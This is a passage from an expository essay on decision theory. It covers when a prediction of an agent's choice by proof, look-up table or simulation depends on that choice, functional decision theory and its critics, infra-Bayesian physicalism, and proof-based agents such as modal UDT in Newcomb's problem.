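| Proof that is a trace | Yes if calculated line by line, no if found by blind search | Yes | Yes |
| Proof by invariant | No | No | Yes |
| Look-up table | No | No | Yes |
| Forecast from past behaviour | No | No | Only if it would never be wrong |

A *look-up table* lists the agent's action for every possible description, and the predictor finds the right entry. If descriptions are 1,000 bits long, the table needs more than 10^301 entries, so it is possible only in principle. Philosophers often discuss such tables, following Ned Block, because a large enough one could behave exactly like a person. Chalmers notes that if states are single labels, an infinite table would count as implementing the same automaton as the person. He finds it troubling that the table would then be as conscious as we are. A table meets none of the constraints he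 places on states with parts, because its entries don't interact.

The forecaster has only a record of the agent's behaviour. If a program has returned 2 for 1, 10 for 5 and 200 for 100, the forecaster may guess that the program doubles its input and predict that it will return 20,000 for 10,000. The forecaster is then running its own model, which could be nothing like the program. If the program does double its input, and does so the same way the model does, the forecaster happens to be running the program too.

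Look-up tables and forecasts can also depend on past runs of the agent. Someone may have filled in the table by running the agent on each description, and the forecaster's record comes from earlier runs on other inputs. Whether the prediction contains a run then depends on where we take the predictor's process to begin. If someone ran the agent last week on the very description it will face tomorrow and stored the answer in the table, it would be misleading to say that the prediction involved no run. There was no run at any stage if someone used invariants to fill in the table.

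All three accounts agree about the emulator and disagree mainly about proofs by invariant and look-up tables. The answers in the right-hand column are wrong in both cases, for the same reason that the painted sign does not run the Counter. A proof by invariant and an emulator might still share something important that a sign lacks, such as the way the prediction depends on what the agent does. That possibility is a reason to study dependence separately, rather than to call everything with the right output a run.

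### Can a process be partly an instance?

Chalmers's condition gives a yes-or-no answer for a given program and a given system, apart from some vagueness about how reliable the transitions have to be. But we can describe the same agent in more or less detail. As Chalmers points out, any system that implements a complex computation also implements many simpler ones, regardless of which of them we are interested in discussing.

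The Comparer, for example, can be described by every value it stores and where, by the two payoffs and their comparison, or just by the action it takes for each possible estimate. An emulator matches all three descriptions. A predictor that calculates the two payoffs matches the last two, and a predictor that uses the threshold 0.5005 matches only the last. Even the abstract interpreter that tracks whether the Counter's n is even or odd shares a very simple program with the Counter, one that starts at "even" and stays there. In this sense, being an instance of the agent comes in degrees, depending on how detailed a description the process shares with it.

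These degrees don't form a single scale. One predictor might calculate the Comparer's exact payoff for one-boxing and prove only that two-boxing pays less than $20,000, while another calculates the exact payoff for two-boxing and proves only that one-boxing pays more than $900,000. Neither is closer to being a run of the Comparer. A process can also run part of an agent in a more ordinary sense, for example by executing the Counter's first hundred passes and using the invariant for the rest.

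Egan suggests that the level of description that matters depends on the user. Even if a rock's microscopic states happened to behave like an adding machine, nobody could use the rock as a calculator, because people can't tell those states apart. The predictor in Newcomb's problem uses only the agent's action, so the coarsest description is enough for it. An agent that wonders whether it is inside the predictor needs a finer description, because it can observe its own intermediate figures as well as the action it returns.

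## Whether a proved prediction depends on the agent's choice

Changing the last line of the chess-playing agent would change the prediction, but it would also produce a different program. The original program's output of "one box" is a mathematical fact, like 2 + 2 = 4, and in that sense it couldn't have been different. Anyone who holds that a prediction depends on the output has to explain how it can depend on a fixed mathematical fact.

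### Two calculators

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) imagine two calculators on opposite sides of the globe that both compute 6288 + 1048. The calculators may differ in design and don't signal each other, but anyone who sees 7336 on one can be fairly sure that the other will show it too. They say that when two physical systems compute the same function, their behaviour *subjunctively depends* on that function, which is *logical dependence*. They count causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence, since a scribe who copies down a calculator's display would write something else if the display were different. Coincidence doesn't count. If calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris instead would not change the one in Tokyo.

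*Functional decision theory* (FDT) uses this relation where causal decision theory uses causation. A causal reasoner imagines a different action and changes only what the action causes. An FDT agent imagines that its decision function has a different output, and changes everything that depends on that output. For Newcomb's problem, the diagram is:

```
                          ┌──> act ────────────────────────┐
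output of the agent's ────┤                                ├──> payoff
decision function         └──> prediction ──> opaque box ──┘
```

The diagram has no arrow between the act and the prediction. A causal reasoner intervenes on "act", which doesn't change what is in the opaque box. An FDT agent intervenes on the output at the left of the diagram, which changes both the act and the prediction. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the FDT agent's expected payoffs are the same as the Comparer's, and it one-boxes.

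Yudkowsky and Soares allow the predictor to use a mental model of the agent, notes on scratch paper, or a computer simulation. Levinstein and Soares go further in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, where Death may predict which city a traveller will be in just by looking it up in an appointment book. They hold that Death's location depends on the traveller's decision as long as the book is reliable. They contrast this with a predictor who looks only at eye colour, in a world where 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes. She is usually right about blue-eyed people, but her prediction about any one of them would be the same whatever that person decided. A blue-eyed FDT agent who knows this takes both boxes.

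A predictor that proves one theorem about one agent doesn't clearly meet Yudkowsky and Soares's definition, because it may be unable to predict what the agent would do on any other input. Such a predictor probably doesn't compute the agent's function, and the appointment book certainly doesn't. The cases in *Cheating Death in Damascus* suggest a better test, which is whether the prediction would have been different if the agent's output had been different. This is also what matters for the agent's payoff.

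### How a proof can miss a one-boxer

Suppose the agent always halts and the simulator has time to run it. The simulator fills the opaque box exactly when the run returns "one box", so two conditionals hold:

- If the agent one-boxes, the box is full.
- If the agent two-boxes, the box is empty.

A *cautious prover* fills the box only if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that the agent one-boxes (□_k(the agent one-boxes)). Because its proof system is sound, it never fills the box for a two-boxer, so the second conditional holds. The first can fail, because the shortest proof that the agent one-boxes may have more than k symbols.

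A *generous prover* fills the box unless it finds a proof of at most k symbols that the agent two-boxes. Because the proof system is sound, the prover never finds such a proof for a one-boxer, so every one-boxer gets a full box and the first conditional holds. The second conditional fails for a two-boxer whose choice has no proof that short, and that agent gets $1,001,000.

| Agent returns | Proof within k symbols? | Simulator | Cautious prover | Generous prover |
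|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box | Yes | Full | Full | Full |
| One box | No | Full | Empty (wrong) | Full |
| Both boxes | Yes | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| Both boxes | No | Empty | Empty | Full (wrong) |

Suppose each prover faces 500 one-boxers and 500 two-boxers, and 400 agents in each group have a short proof of what they will choose. The cautious prover fills 400 boxes, all for one-boxers, and leaves 600 empty, including 100 for one-boxers. The generous prover fills 600 boxes, including 100 for two-boxers, and leaves 400 empty, all for two-boxers. Both are right about 900 agents. With the cautious prover, one-boxers average $800,000 and two-boxers $1,000. With the generous one, the averages are $1,000,000 and $201,000. One-boxers average $799,000 more in both cases, so the gap alone isn't enough to tell which default the predictor uses.

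For a single agent, the default can matter a great deal. If an agent one-boxes and the cautious prover has filled its box, soundness guarantees that the box would have been empty if the agent had two-boxed. A two-boxer with an empty box has no matching guarantee, because one-boxing would have filled the box only if there had also been a short proof that the agent one-boxes.

Some agents' outputs make no difference to a prover's prediction. Suppose the *Grinder* makes a calculation of a hundred million steps that has no shortcut, and one-boxes if the result is even. If k is 10,000, no proof of either output fits within that limit, so the cautious prover leaves the box empty and the generous prover fills it, whatever the result. Both provers have the Grinder's code and reason correctly about it, but only a simulator's prediction would depend on what the Grinder returns.

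A predictor could search for both proofs, but with the Grinder it would find neither and would still need a default. It could run the agent whenever both searches fail, but it would then be simulating exactly the agents it can't predict by proof search. Raising k far enough lets the search succeed for any one agent that halts, but the contrary agent stays in the second row of the table however large k is, if its own search grows along with k.

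### The code as a common cause

A causal decision theorist can accept all of this and still take both boxes. The agent's code caused the predictor's theorem, because the predictor read it, and will also cause the agent's action. Two effects of one cause can match without either depending on the other. In the *smoking lesion problem*, an imaginary lesion makes people enjoy smoking and also gives them cancer. Smoking itself is harmless, and giving it up would not remove the lesion. According to the causal theorist, one-boxing is the same mistake as giving up smoking in this case, since the agent's act can't change the code that the predictor read.

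Yudkowsky and Soares reply that calculators can agree without a common cause. If two calculators on different sides of the universe gave the same sum, we might suspect that humans and aliens had discovered arithmetic independently. A predictor that works by proof can come close to this kind of agreement with an agent. Suppose it proves that program number 5,000 returns "one box" before anyone has written that program. Years later somebody writes it independently and sets it in front of the boxes. The predictor still has to look at the agent to know which stored theorem applies, so the code causes it to select that theorem. But the code did not cause the predictor to prove "one box" rather than "both boxes". It proved "one box" because that is what program 5,000 returns, which is a mathematical fact and not an event in anyone's past.

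This shows that the common cause does not fully explain why the prediction matches the act. It doesn't show that the agent controls whatever else explains the match, since a causal theorist can say that the agent has no more control over arithmetic than over the past.

A case of Arif Ahmed's, which Levinstein and Soares discuss, is harder for the causal theorist. Death has predicted whether the agent will be in Damascus or Aleppo and has already gone there, and the agent dies if it goes to the same city. It values its life at $1,000. For $1 it can buy a truly random coin and let the coin choose the city. Death can't predict the coin, but he is always right about an agent that doesn't use it. The causal theorist treats Death's location as fixed, so the agent's chances of surviving in the two cities add up to 1. At least one city therefore offers an even chance or better, worth $500 or more,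 while the coin offers an even chance minus its $1 price, or $499. So the causal theorist advises against buying the coin, even though the agent knows that it will die without it.

This argument still holds if Death reads the agent's code and proves where it will go, provided that his proof search succeeds. Refusing the coin does seem wrong, because the causal theorist treats Death's location as fixed while the agent deliberates. The case supports FDT less decisively, because any theory that takes the correlation into account will recommend the coin.

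Another defence of FDT concerns which instance of an algorithm counts as the agent. According to *Notes on "Can you control the past?"*, if the universe contains several instances of your algorithm, no further fact determines which one is really you, so controlling a distant instance is no more magical than controlling the nearby one. This may help in cases with twins and simulators. It helps much less with a proof by invariant, which contains no second instance that could be the agent, so a defender of FDT has to rely solely on the prediction's dependence on the agent's choice.

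The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, objects to how they describe the dependence. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), he considers an agent in front of an empty box that nothing it does can affect. In ordinary English, if the agent were to take only that box, it would get an empty box, even if the box was empty because of a predictor. Schwarz therefore thinks FDT should be stated explicitly in terms of supposing a different output of the decision function, rather than a different act. The correction is fair, and the diagram already follows it.

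Schwarz also rejects the advice that FDT gives. Suppose you could pay a blackmailer $1, once, to avoid ruin. FDT recommends refusing, because blackmailers tend to avoid people who would refuse, but Schwarz points out that you are already being blackmailed. In another of his cases, having children would make your life miserable, but your father probably followed FDT when he faced the same choice. If FDT recommended against having children, you might never have existed, so FDT recommends that you have them. Schwarz calls such recommendations insane, though he admits that neither side can prove its judgement about the blackmail case from neutral premises. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* describes the debate as an impasse. One can accept that a prediction depends on the agent's output, as the father's choice supposedly does here, without accepting that a rational agent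 should act on that dependence.

### Supposing that arithmetic were different

To test for dependence, we ask what the predictor would have concluded if the agent's output had been different. For a deterministic program and a fixed input, this means supposing something mathematically impossible. For example, if 6288 + 1048 were 7337, then 7336 would equal 7337, since the sum is also 7336. Subtracting 7336 from both sides gives 0 = 1, from which every other statement follows.

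Schwarz argues that FDT fails if impossible suppositions work as they do in proofs by contradiction, where anything follows from them. Supposing that FDT recommends two-boxing in Newcomb's problem would then imply both that the opaque box is empty and that it contains $1,000,000. He also worries that an agent making such a supposition would have probabilities that break the usual rules. The agent presumably remains certain of the basic facts of arithmetic, and some of these facts together imply that the supposition is false.

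He also asks whether, if we suppose that FDT gives a different answer to one problem, we may keep its answer to a second problem fixed. This question is especially acute for proofs by invariant. Suppose the Counter returned "both boxes". Then n would be odd after 10^100 passes, so something in the four-line proof would have to be wrong. The Counter's code doesn't determine which mistake to suppose, but the choice affects other predictions. If the mistake is in line 2, where adding 2 to an even number gives an even number, the prediction for a Counter with only nine passes fails too, because it relies on the same line. If adding 2 goes wrong only at some pass after the ninth, the prediction for nine passes still holds.

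Simulation has some of the same difficulty. To suppose that a Counter with three passes returned "both boxes", we would have to suppose that one of its three additions came out differently, and choose which one. But a simulator performs the same additions as the agent, so it is natural to suppose the same change in both. A proof by invariant may have no step that corresponds to the changed addition.

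Yudkowsky and Soares consider the problem technical rather than philosophical. They note that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. They add that FDT agents need to answer only narrow questions, such as how a predictor's forecast would change. This reply is not fully convincing. Nobody knows whether the twin prime conjecture is true, whereas an agent that has seen a proof of its own output would have to suppose the opposite of something already proved, which is harder. Levinstein and Soares acknowledge that such suppositions still lack a full theory.

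Schwarz suggests that the agent can avoid impossible suppositions by supposing instead that it is *the kind of agent* that one-boxes in this problem. This is an ordinary possibility, because such agents could exist. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a related proposal, in which the agent imagines using some other decision function. They object that the predictor made its forecast from the actual function, so the agent still has to imagine the predictor forecasting as if that function behaved differently. This objection doesn't apply to Schwarz's suggestion if the agent also supposes that the predictor read different code. If the agent had been a different program, the predictor would have read that program's code and proved a different theorem, and arithmetic would be unchanged.

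For predictors that read the agent's source code, Schwarz's suggestion seems better. But it doesn't cover the calculators on different sides of the universe, because even if the calculator here were different, the distant one would be the same. It is also incomplete for a predictor that works by proof. A cautious prover would fill the box for a one-boxing Counter but not for a one-boxing Grinder, so "if the agent were a one-boxer, the box would be full" has no definite truth value until we specify which program to imagine in the agent's place. This problem doesn't arise for a simulator, which would fill the box for any program that one-boxes.

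### Which algorithm is the agent running?

The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *A critique of functional decision theory* (2019) that FDT is deeply indeterminate, because there is no fact of the matter about whether a physical process implements a particular algorithm. If he is right, there is no fact about whether two calculators compute the same function, and Yudkowsky and Soares's definition of dependence has nothing definite to apply to. One reply is to defend a strict account of implementation, as Chalmers does.

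For prediction by proof, a simpler reply answers much of the objection. The predictor proves a theorem about program number e, which is a mathematical object, so the theorem's truth does not depend on what the predictor's computer implements. The prediction does require the robot in front of the boxes to behave as program e does, but only its final action has to match, and the number of boxes it takes does not depend on how anyone interprets its internal states. The objection still applies when a predictor uses a rough model of the agent, because someone must then say which algorithms are similar enough. Levinstein and Soares admit that they have no theory of this either.

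MacAskill also argues that FDT fails to one-box in most versions of Newcomb's problem. This can happen with the eye-colour predictor, and most real forecasts of human behaviour are probably more like hers than like a proof. This limits how often FDT recommends one-boxing, but it doesn't undermine the claim that a proof from source code depends on the agent's output.

He also objects to implausible discontinuities, where an arbitrarily small change to the world changes what is rational. Suppose a predictor uses proof with probability p and otherwise looks at eye colour, and the agent's action has a short proof whichever action it takes. An FDT agent gains 1,000,000p − 1,000 dollars on average by one-boxing, so it one-boxes when p is above 0.001. The gain changes smoothly with p, and it is not unusual for the better action to switch at some point. Proof length does produce a jump. If the shortest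 proof that an agent one-boxes has 10,000 symbols, a cautious prover fills the box when its length limit k is 10,000 and leaves it empty when k is 9,999. But this tiny change in the predictor makes a $1,000,000 difference to the agent, so we would expect a decision theory to respond to it.

### A formal criterion

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on theories of rational agents, said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that nobody had fully formalized functional decision theory. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) gives a mathematical account of which computations a physical universe runs. The account is "infra-Bayesian" because it represents beliefs as sets of probability distributions, so a reasoner can leave a program's output completely open instead of giving each possible output a probability.

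Their main tool is the *bridge transform*. Leaving probabilities aside for the moment, it works as follows:

1. List the *computational universes*. Each one assigns an output to every program under consideration. Only one of them is mathematically correct, but the reasoner may not know which.
2. State a physical hypothesis, which specifies the combinations of computational universe and physical state that can occur.
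3. Take one of these combinations, and choose a set α of computational universes that includes the one in it. Replace that universe with each other member of α in turn, without touching the physical state. If the hypothesis allows every resulting combination, α passes.
4. If every α that passes contains only universes in which a program has the same output, the physical state settles that output, and the program is definitely running. If some α that passes contains universes with different outputs, the program need not be running.

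In a simple example, a program outputs 0 or 1 and the world contains only a lamp. If the lamp is on whatever the program outputs, changing the output while leaving the lamp alone gives another allowed combination, so the program need not be running. If the lamp is on exactly when the output is 1, the same change gives a forbidden combination, so the program is running.

If the output changes only the probability that the lamp is on, we can still bound the probability that the program is running. Suppose the lamp is on with probability 0.9 if the output is 0 and with probability 0.3 if it is 1. These distributions overlap by 0.3 for "on" and 0.1 for "off", so the probability that the program is not running is at most 0.4, and the probability that it is running is at least 0.6.

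The transform never proves that a program is not running, because a set with only one member always passes. Kosoy and Appel explain that a closer look at the world might reveal small features that depend on further computations.

The following is an inference from their definitions, not one of their results. Suppose the universe consists only of a sheet of paper. If a search limited to k symbols finds a proof that agent A one-boxes, the sheet bears that proof. Otherwise it is blank. The computational universes specify A's output and the result of the search. Whether the prediction depends on A's choice is determined by which combinations of output and search result the hypothesis allows.

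| What the hypothesis includes about A and the search | Sheet with a proof | Blank sheet |
|---|---|---|
| No connection between them | A need not be running | A need not be running |
| If the search succeeds, A one-boxes (soundness) | A is running | A need not be running |
| The search succeeds exactly when A one-boxes | A is running | A is running |
| Soundness, and the fact that A one-boxes | A is running | A is running |

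In the second row, a sheet with a proof is compatible only with universes in which A one-boxes, but a blank sheet is compatible with both outputs. This is the same one-sided dependence as with the cautious prover. The third row describes an agent like the Counter, which has a short proof if it one-boxes, and the dependence is two-sided.

The last row is trivial because the hypothesis already fixes A's output. A would count as running even if the universe contained only a rock. Kosoy makes the same point about 2 + 2 in a reply to a reader. The universe always counts as running that computation, so asking whether it does is meaningful only while the result is uncertain. Someone who has read and accepted the proof therefore can't use the criterion to determine whether the sheet runs A. The criterion is also trivial for a universe in which the sheet *must* contain the proof, if the hypothesis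 includes soundness.

By this criterion, the Counter's four-line proof can count as running the Counter, although nothing on the sheet passes through any of its 10^100 states. That is implausible if "running" has its usual meaning. But Kosoy and Appel expect a program in one of their own examples to be realized because the physical state encodes its output. Their criterion therefore tests whether the world carries information about what a program returns, which is much closer to logical dependence than to execution. Read that way, its verdicts on the sheet are sensible, and applying it doesn't require supposing anything known to be false, since it involves only outputs that the hypothesis leaves open.

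These verdicts are harder to accept when they are used to assign value, as Kosoy and Appel use them. They assume that value depends on which computations a universe runs, and their theory requires, roughly, that running more computations is never worse. Kosoy notes that for an agent that cares only about its own experiences, an additional copy of itself can then never make things worse on balance. If a printed proof counts as running the agent, an additional proof can't make things worse either, and it seems strange for a selfish agent to be sure of that. Kosoy thinks the strongest objection to the theory comes from this requirement. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* presents new definitions that remove the requirement.

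## How an agent reasons when it is predicted by proof

An agent that has its own source code and the predictor's can also use proofs. It can try to prove what each of its actions leads to and then take the best one. Most work on such agents starts from *updateless decision theory* (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. As Benson-Tilsen (2014) explains in *UDT with Known Search Order*, a UDT agent compares policies, which are rules that assign an action to every possible observation. It follows the policy with the highest expected payoff, given that its algorithm always follows that policy. In Newcomb's problem the agent has only one possible observation, so a policy is just an action.

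### Choosing by proof

Newcomb's problem can be written as one program that contains both the predictor and the agent:

```
world():
  large := 1000000 if predictor() returns "one box", otherwise 0
  if agent() returns "one box", return large
  otherwise return large + 1000
```

In *Controlling Constant Programs*, Vladimir Nesov asks how an agent could influence a program like this, which takes no input and so has a fixed output. The predictor may be a completely different program from the agent, as long as both return the same action. An agent that treats only the call to agent() as under its control will conclude that taking both boxes adds $1,000. Nesov's agent doesn't assume in advance which parts of the program depend on it. It looks for proofs of conditionals such as these:

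- If agent() returns "one box", world() returns 1,000,000.
- If agent() returns "both boxes", world() returns 1,000.

After proving both conditionals, the agent one-boxes. It doesn't need to imagine that arithmetic is different, because "if" has its usual meaning in logic. A conditional is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Since the agent one-boxes, the conditional about taking both boxes is true only because its first part is false. The agent can still use that conditional, because it couldn't prove in advance which action it would take.

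### When the predictor runs the agent

*A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, which Vladimir Slepnev posted in 2011, gives a complete procedure. The agent has an *oracle*, an imaginary device that immediately answers whether PA proves a given sentence, so its searches always finish. This *oracle agent* works in three steps:

1. If PA proves that the agent does not take some action, take that action.
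2. For each action, find a payoff u such that PA proves "if the agent takes this action, the payoff is u". Give up if some action has no such proof.
3. Take the action with the highest payoff found.

Suppose the predictor simulates the agent, so that predictor() is another call to agent(). PA can then prove both of Nesov's conditionals from the code of world(), without using the code of agent(). If agent() returns "one box", so does predictor(), and the payoff is $1,000,000. If agent() returns "both boxes", so does predictor(), and the payoff is $1,000.

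The agent can't find some other payoff for one-boxing, such as $42. If PA proved that one-boxing pays both $42 and $1,000,000, it would also prove that the agent doesn't one-box, because the payoff can't be both. Step 1 would then make the agent one-box, and PA would have proved something false. PA is sound, so this doesn't happen, and the agent one-boxes and receives $1,000,000.

### Misleading proofs

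Step 1 looks perverse, but the agent can go badly wrong without it. In the *five-and-ten problem*, an agent chooses between a $5 note and a $10 note, and its payoff is the value of the note. Suppose the agent has no step 1 and tests possible payoffs one at a time, recording the first that PA proves. For the five it tests $5 first. For the ten it tests $0 first and $10 later. Benson-Tilsen shows how such an agent can end up with the five:

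1. Suppose PA proves that the agent takes the five.
2. Then PA also proves that the agent doesn't take the ten.
3. So PA proves "if the agent takes the ten, the payoff is $0", because the first part is false.
4. The agent tests $0 first for the ten and records it. It records $5 for the five, and takes the five.
5. PA can carry out this reasoning about the agent's code, so it proves that if "the agent takes the five" is provable, then it is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that the agent takes the five.

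The agent therefore takes the five, and every conditional it relied on is true. The chain of worlds gives the same answer. At world 0 everything counts as provable, so the agent records $5 for the five and $0 for the ten, and takes the five. It didn't take the ten there, so the conditional about the ten is true at world 0 and counts as provable at world 1. The same happens at every later world.

The result depends on the order of the tests and on the agent's ability to prove facts about that order. If the agent tested $0 first for both notes and broke ties in favour of the ten, it would take the ten at world 0 and receive $10. The statement "If the agent takes the ten, the payoff is $0" would then be false at world 0, and from world 1 on the agent would record the correct payoff of $10.

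An earlier version of Slepnev's agent searched for proofs up to a fixed length, which he hoped would be enough to find the useful ones. He was dissatisfied with this because the limit was arbitrary. A reader suggested that the agent ignore a conditional when there is a shorter proof that its first part is false or that its second part is true. Slepnev replied that someone could adjust the formal system to make some proofs longer than others, so the agent's behaviour would depend on details of the proof order that nobody knows how to reason about in general.

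### The chicken rule and its costs

The usual fix is step 1 of the oracle agent, which decision theorists call *playing chicken with the universe*. If PA proved that the agent won't take the ten, the agent would take it and make the theorem false. A sound system therefore contains no such proof, so the misleading conditional can't be derived from one.

Testing payoffs from the highest down has much the same effect. If PA proved that the agent won't take the ten, it would also prove that taking the ten pays $1,000,000, and an agent that tested such a high figure first would take the ten. For agents that test payoffs in a known order, Benson-Tilsen proves that the only orders that guarantee the best action for all possible true payoffs are those in which the first figure tested for each action is at least as high as any possible payoff.

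The rule prevents the agent from knowing its own choice. If PA proved that the agent takes the ten, it would also prove that the agent doesn't take the five, and the rule would then make the agent take the five. Benson-Tilsen describes this as an agent deliberately sabotaging its self-knowledge, and he is unsure whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule. The rule is also hard to extend to agents that use probabilities. In the obvious version, the agent takes any action that has probability 0, but in one framework this may only force the probability to be infinitesimal.

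*Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* considers an agent that pictures a number just before selecting it, so a brain scan can reveal that it will select 5. If an agent with the chicken rule added the scan's result to its axioms, it would have to select a number other than 5. The rule is therefore safe only if the agent's axioms don't include reliable evidence of what it is about to do.

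No predictor that uses the oracle agent's own system can prove what the agent will do. So a cautious prover that searches PA will leave the opaque box empty for an oracle agent that uses PA, even if the search has no length limit. A predictor with stronger axioms can sometimes prove what the agent will do. For example, when the other predictor in Newcomb's problem simulates the agent, the chain of worlds shows that PA+2 is enough to prove that the oracle agent one-boxes.

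### When the predictor searches for a proof

Let predictor() now be a cautious prover that searches PA without a length limit. The call to agent() inside the predictor has gone, and a statement about provability has taken its place. "If I one-box, the payoff is $1,000,000" therefore no longer follows just from replacing agent() with "one box". The agent needs another fact:

If I one-box, then PA proves that I one-box.

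This holds for an agent whose run is sure to finish, because the run can be written out as a proof, though it doesn't hold for every sentence. If PA can prove that an agent will finish, it can also prove that this holds for that agent.

*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* uses this fact to obtain one-boxing. The predictor there searches PA without a limit until it finds a proof of either action, then fills or empties the box accordingly. The agent searches for proofs of at most N symbols in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which are strong enough to prove that PA is sound. It goes through the texts four times, looking for a proof that one of its actions pays $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0. It takes the action in the first proof it finds, and takes both boxes if it finds none. For large N:

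1. The agent's search is finite. If the agent one-boxes, its trace therefore gives a PA proof that it does.
2. PA is sound, so it doesn't also prove that the agent takes both boxes. The predictor finds a proof of one-boxing and fills the box.
3. ZFC can prove lines 1 and 2, so it proves "if I one-box, the payoff is $1,000,000". The proof needs only about log N symbols.
4. The agent finds no proof that an action pays $1,001,000. One-boxing never pays that much. If there were a proof that two-boxing does, the agent would take both boxes, the predictor would prove this and leave the box empty, and the agent's proof would have been wrong.
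5. For the same reason there is no proof that two-boxing pays $1,000,000. The agent finds the proof in line 3, one-boxes, and gets $1,000,000.

The agent could do this in PA itself against a cautious prover, which looks only for proofs of one-boxing, because Line 1 is then enough to show that the predictor fills the box. A procedure like Slepnev's would still require more than PA, because it needs a payoff for every action. To prove that two-boxing pays $1,000, it has to rule out that PA also proves one-boxing, which requires the consistency of PA.

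*Modal UDT* describes an agent that searches for proofs of any length. The agent goes through the payoffs from highest to lowest and, for each payoff, tests the actions in a fixed order. It takes the first action for which PA proves "if I take this action, I get this payoff", or a default action if there is no such proof. *Algorithmic formalization of FDT?* classifies this procedure as one specific algorithm in the family of functional decision theories. The procedure needs an oracle because proof length is unlimited, but *From halting oracles to modal logic* explains how to express such an agent in modal formulas, so the chain of worlds can evaluate it. The table shows this evaluation for a cautious prover that uses PA and tests one-boxing first.

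| World | First conditional that counts as provable | Action | Opaque box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | One-boxing pays $1,001,000 | One box | Full |
| 1 | Two-boxing pays $1,001,000 | Both boxes | Full |
| 2 | Two-boxing pays $1,001,000 | Both boxes | Empty |
| 3 | One-boxing pays $1,000,000 | One box | Empty |
| 4 and later | None | Default | Empty |

Modal UDT settles on its default action and faces an empty box, so it earns $1,000 if the default is two-boxing and $0 if it is one-boxing. The missing fact matters in world 3, where the agent one-boxes but its one-boxing isn't provable, so the box is empty and the conditional about $1,000,000 fails from then on. If the agent tests two-boxing first, it settles on one-boxing and earns $0, because "one-boxing pays $0" becomes the only conditional it can prove. These results are easy to get wrong by hand. Researchers who had worked out the case on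 a whiteboard found a mistake in their proof only after a computer evaluation gave a different result.

### When modal UDT gets the best outcome

Modal UDT does much better when the world runs the agent instead of proving things about it. A decision problem is *provably extensional* if one can prove that the payoff depends only on which action the agent takes. Newcomb's problem with a predictor that simulates the agent is an example. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* recalls a theorem that, for every such problem, modal UDT gets the best available outcome if it searches for proofs in PA plus some suitable axiom. One true axiom that works lists the payoff of each action. The post then proves a stronger result, that modal UDT does at least as well as any other modal decision procedure if modal UDT's proof system can prove what the other procedure would do and what payoff that procedure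 would receive.

There is always an axiom asserting consistency that is strong enough for the agent to choose well. Suppose the $10 note is worth $10 if PA is consistent and nothing otherwise, and modal UDT tests the ten before the five. At world 0, where PA counts as inconsistent, the agent takes the ten and gets nothing. PA therefore does not prove that taking the ten pays $10, and the agent takes the five. If the agent instead searches for proofs in PA+1, which adds the axiom that PA is consistent, world 0 is ruled out and it takes the ten.

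No fixed version of modal UDT is best on every extensional problem, so someone has to choose the axioms after seeing the problem. For any version, one can build a world that computes which action that version takes in it and rewards only the other action. This problem is extensional because the payoff depends only on the action taken, yet that version misses the reward that any agent taking the other action would get.

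The theorem no longer applies when the world refers to the agent only through what is provable about it. Suppose an agent wins a prize in one problem if PA proves that it one-boxes, and in a second problem if PA proves that it two-boxes. An agent that always one-boxes wins the first prize, and an agent that always two-boxes wins the second. But no modal decision procedure wins both, even though it is told which problem it faces. At world 0 every □-statement is true, so the procedure takes the same action there in both problems. If it one-boxes at world 0, PA cannot prove that it two-boxes in the second problem, so it loses the second prize. If it two-boxes at world 0, it loses the first prize for the same reason.

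This is a limitation of modal procedures rather than of agents in general. A short program that checks which problem it faces and returns the matching action wins both prizes, because PA can prove the result of each run. Modal procedures fail because they can respond to the problem only through what is provable about it.

### Agent simulates predictor

Gary Drescher described a version of Newcomb's problem in which extra reasoning power costs the agent money. Suppose the predictor has time for a million steps and the agent has time for a billion. The agent can run the predictor and learn what is in the opaque box. Whatever it learns, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more, so it takes both. The predictor doesn't have time to run the agent, but it can use this short argument to prove that the agent will take both boxes, so it leaves the opaque box empty. An agent too slow to run the predictor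 might have taken only the opaque box and received $1,000,000.

*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* obtains this result by swapping the two proof systems from its successful case. The predictor now searches ZFC for proofs of at most N symbols, and the agent searches PA without a limit, so the agent has more computing power but the predictor has stronger axioms. The predictor's search is finite, so PA can prove its verdict from the trace, whatever that verdict is.

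- If the verdict is "full", PA proves that two-boxing pays $1,001,000, and the agent takes both boxes.
- If the verdict is "empty", PA proves that two-boxing pays $1,000 and proves nothing better about either action, and the agent again takes both boxes.

ZFC can prove all of this quickly, because it proves that PA is sound. The predictor therefore proves that the agent will take both boxes, and leaves the opaque box empty.

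A commenter on the post suggests that two-boxing might be right here, since the agent's system doesn't prove that the predictor's system is consistent, but still finds it worrying that PA proves "if I one-box, the payoff is $0" and doesn't prove "if I one-box, the payoff is $1,000,000". The worry seems justified. PA proves the conditional about $0 only because it proves that the box is empty, so the conditional doesn't show what the predictor would have concluded if the agent had one-boxed. The chicken rule doesn't help, because it blocks proofs about the agent's own action, and this problem comes from a proof about the predictor's action.

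Some people question whether the problem is fair, because the payoff depends on how the agent reaches its decision and not just on the decision. An agent that one-boxes after a calculation too long for the predictor to follow gets an empty box, as the Grinder does with a cautious prover. But the predictor fills the box whenever it can tell that the agent will one-box, and an agent can often make that easier to tell. The complaint would be stronger if the predictor rewarded something arbitrary, such as choosing options in alphabetical order.

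### Choosing a policy before learning the verdict

An agent that can run the predictor has four policies, which differ in what the agent does after each verdict. The payoffs below are for a cautious prover with a limit of k symbols, when k is large and the agent adopts its policy by a short calculation.

| If the verdict is "full" | If the verdict is "empty" | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| One box | One box | $1,000,000 |
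| Both boxes | Both boxes | $1,000 |
| One box | Both boxes | $1,000,000 |
| Both boxes | One box | $0 |

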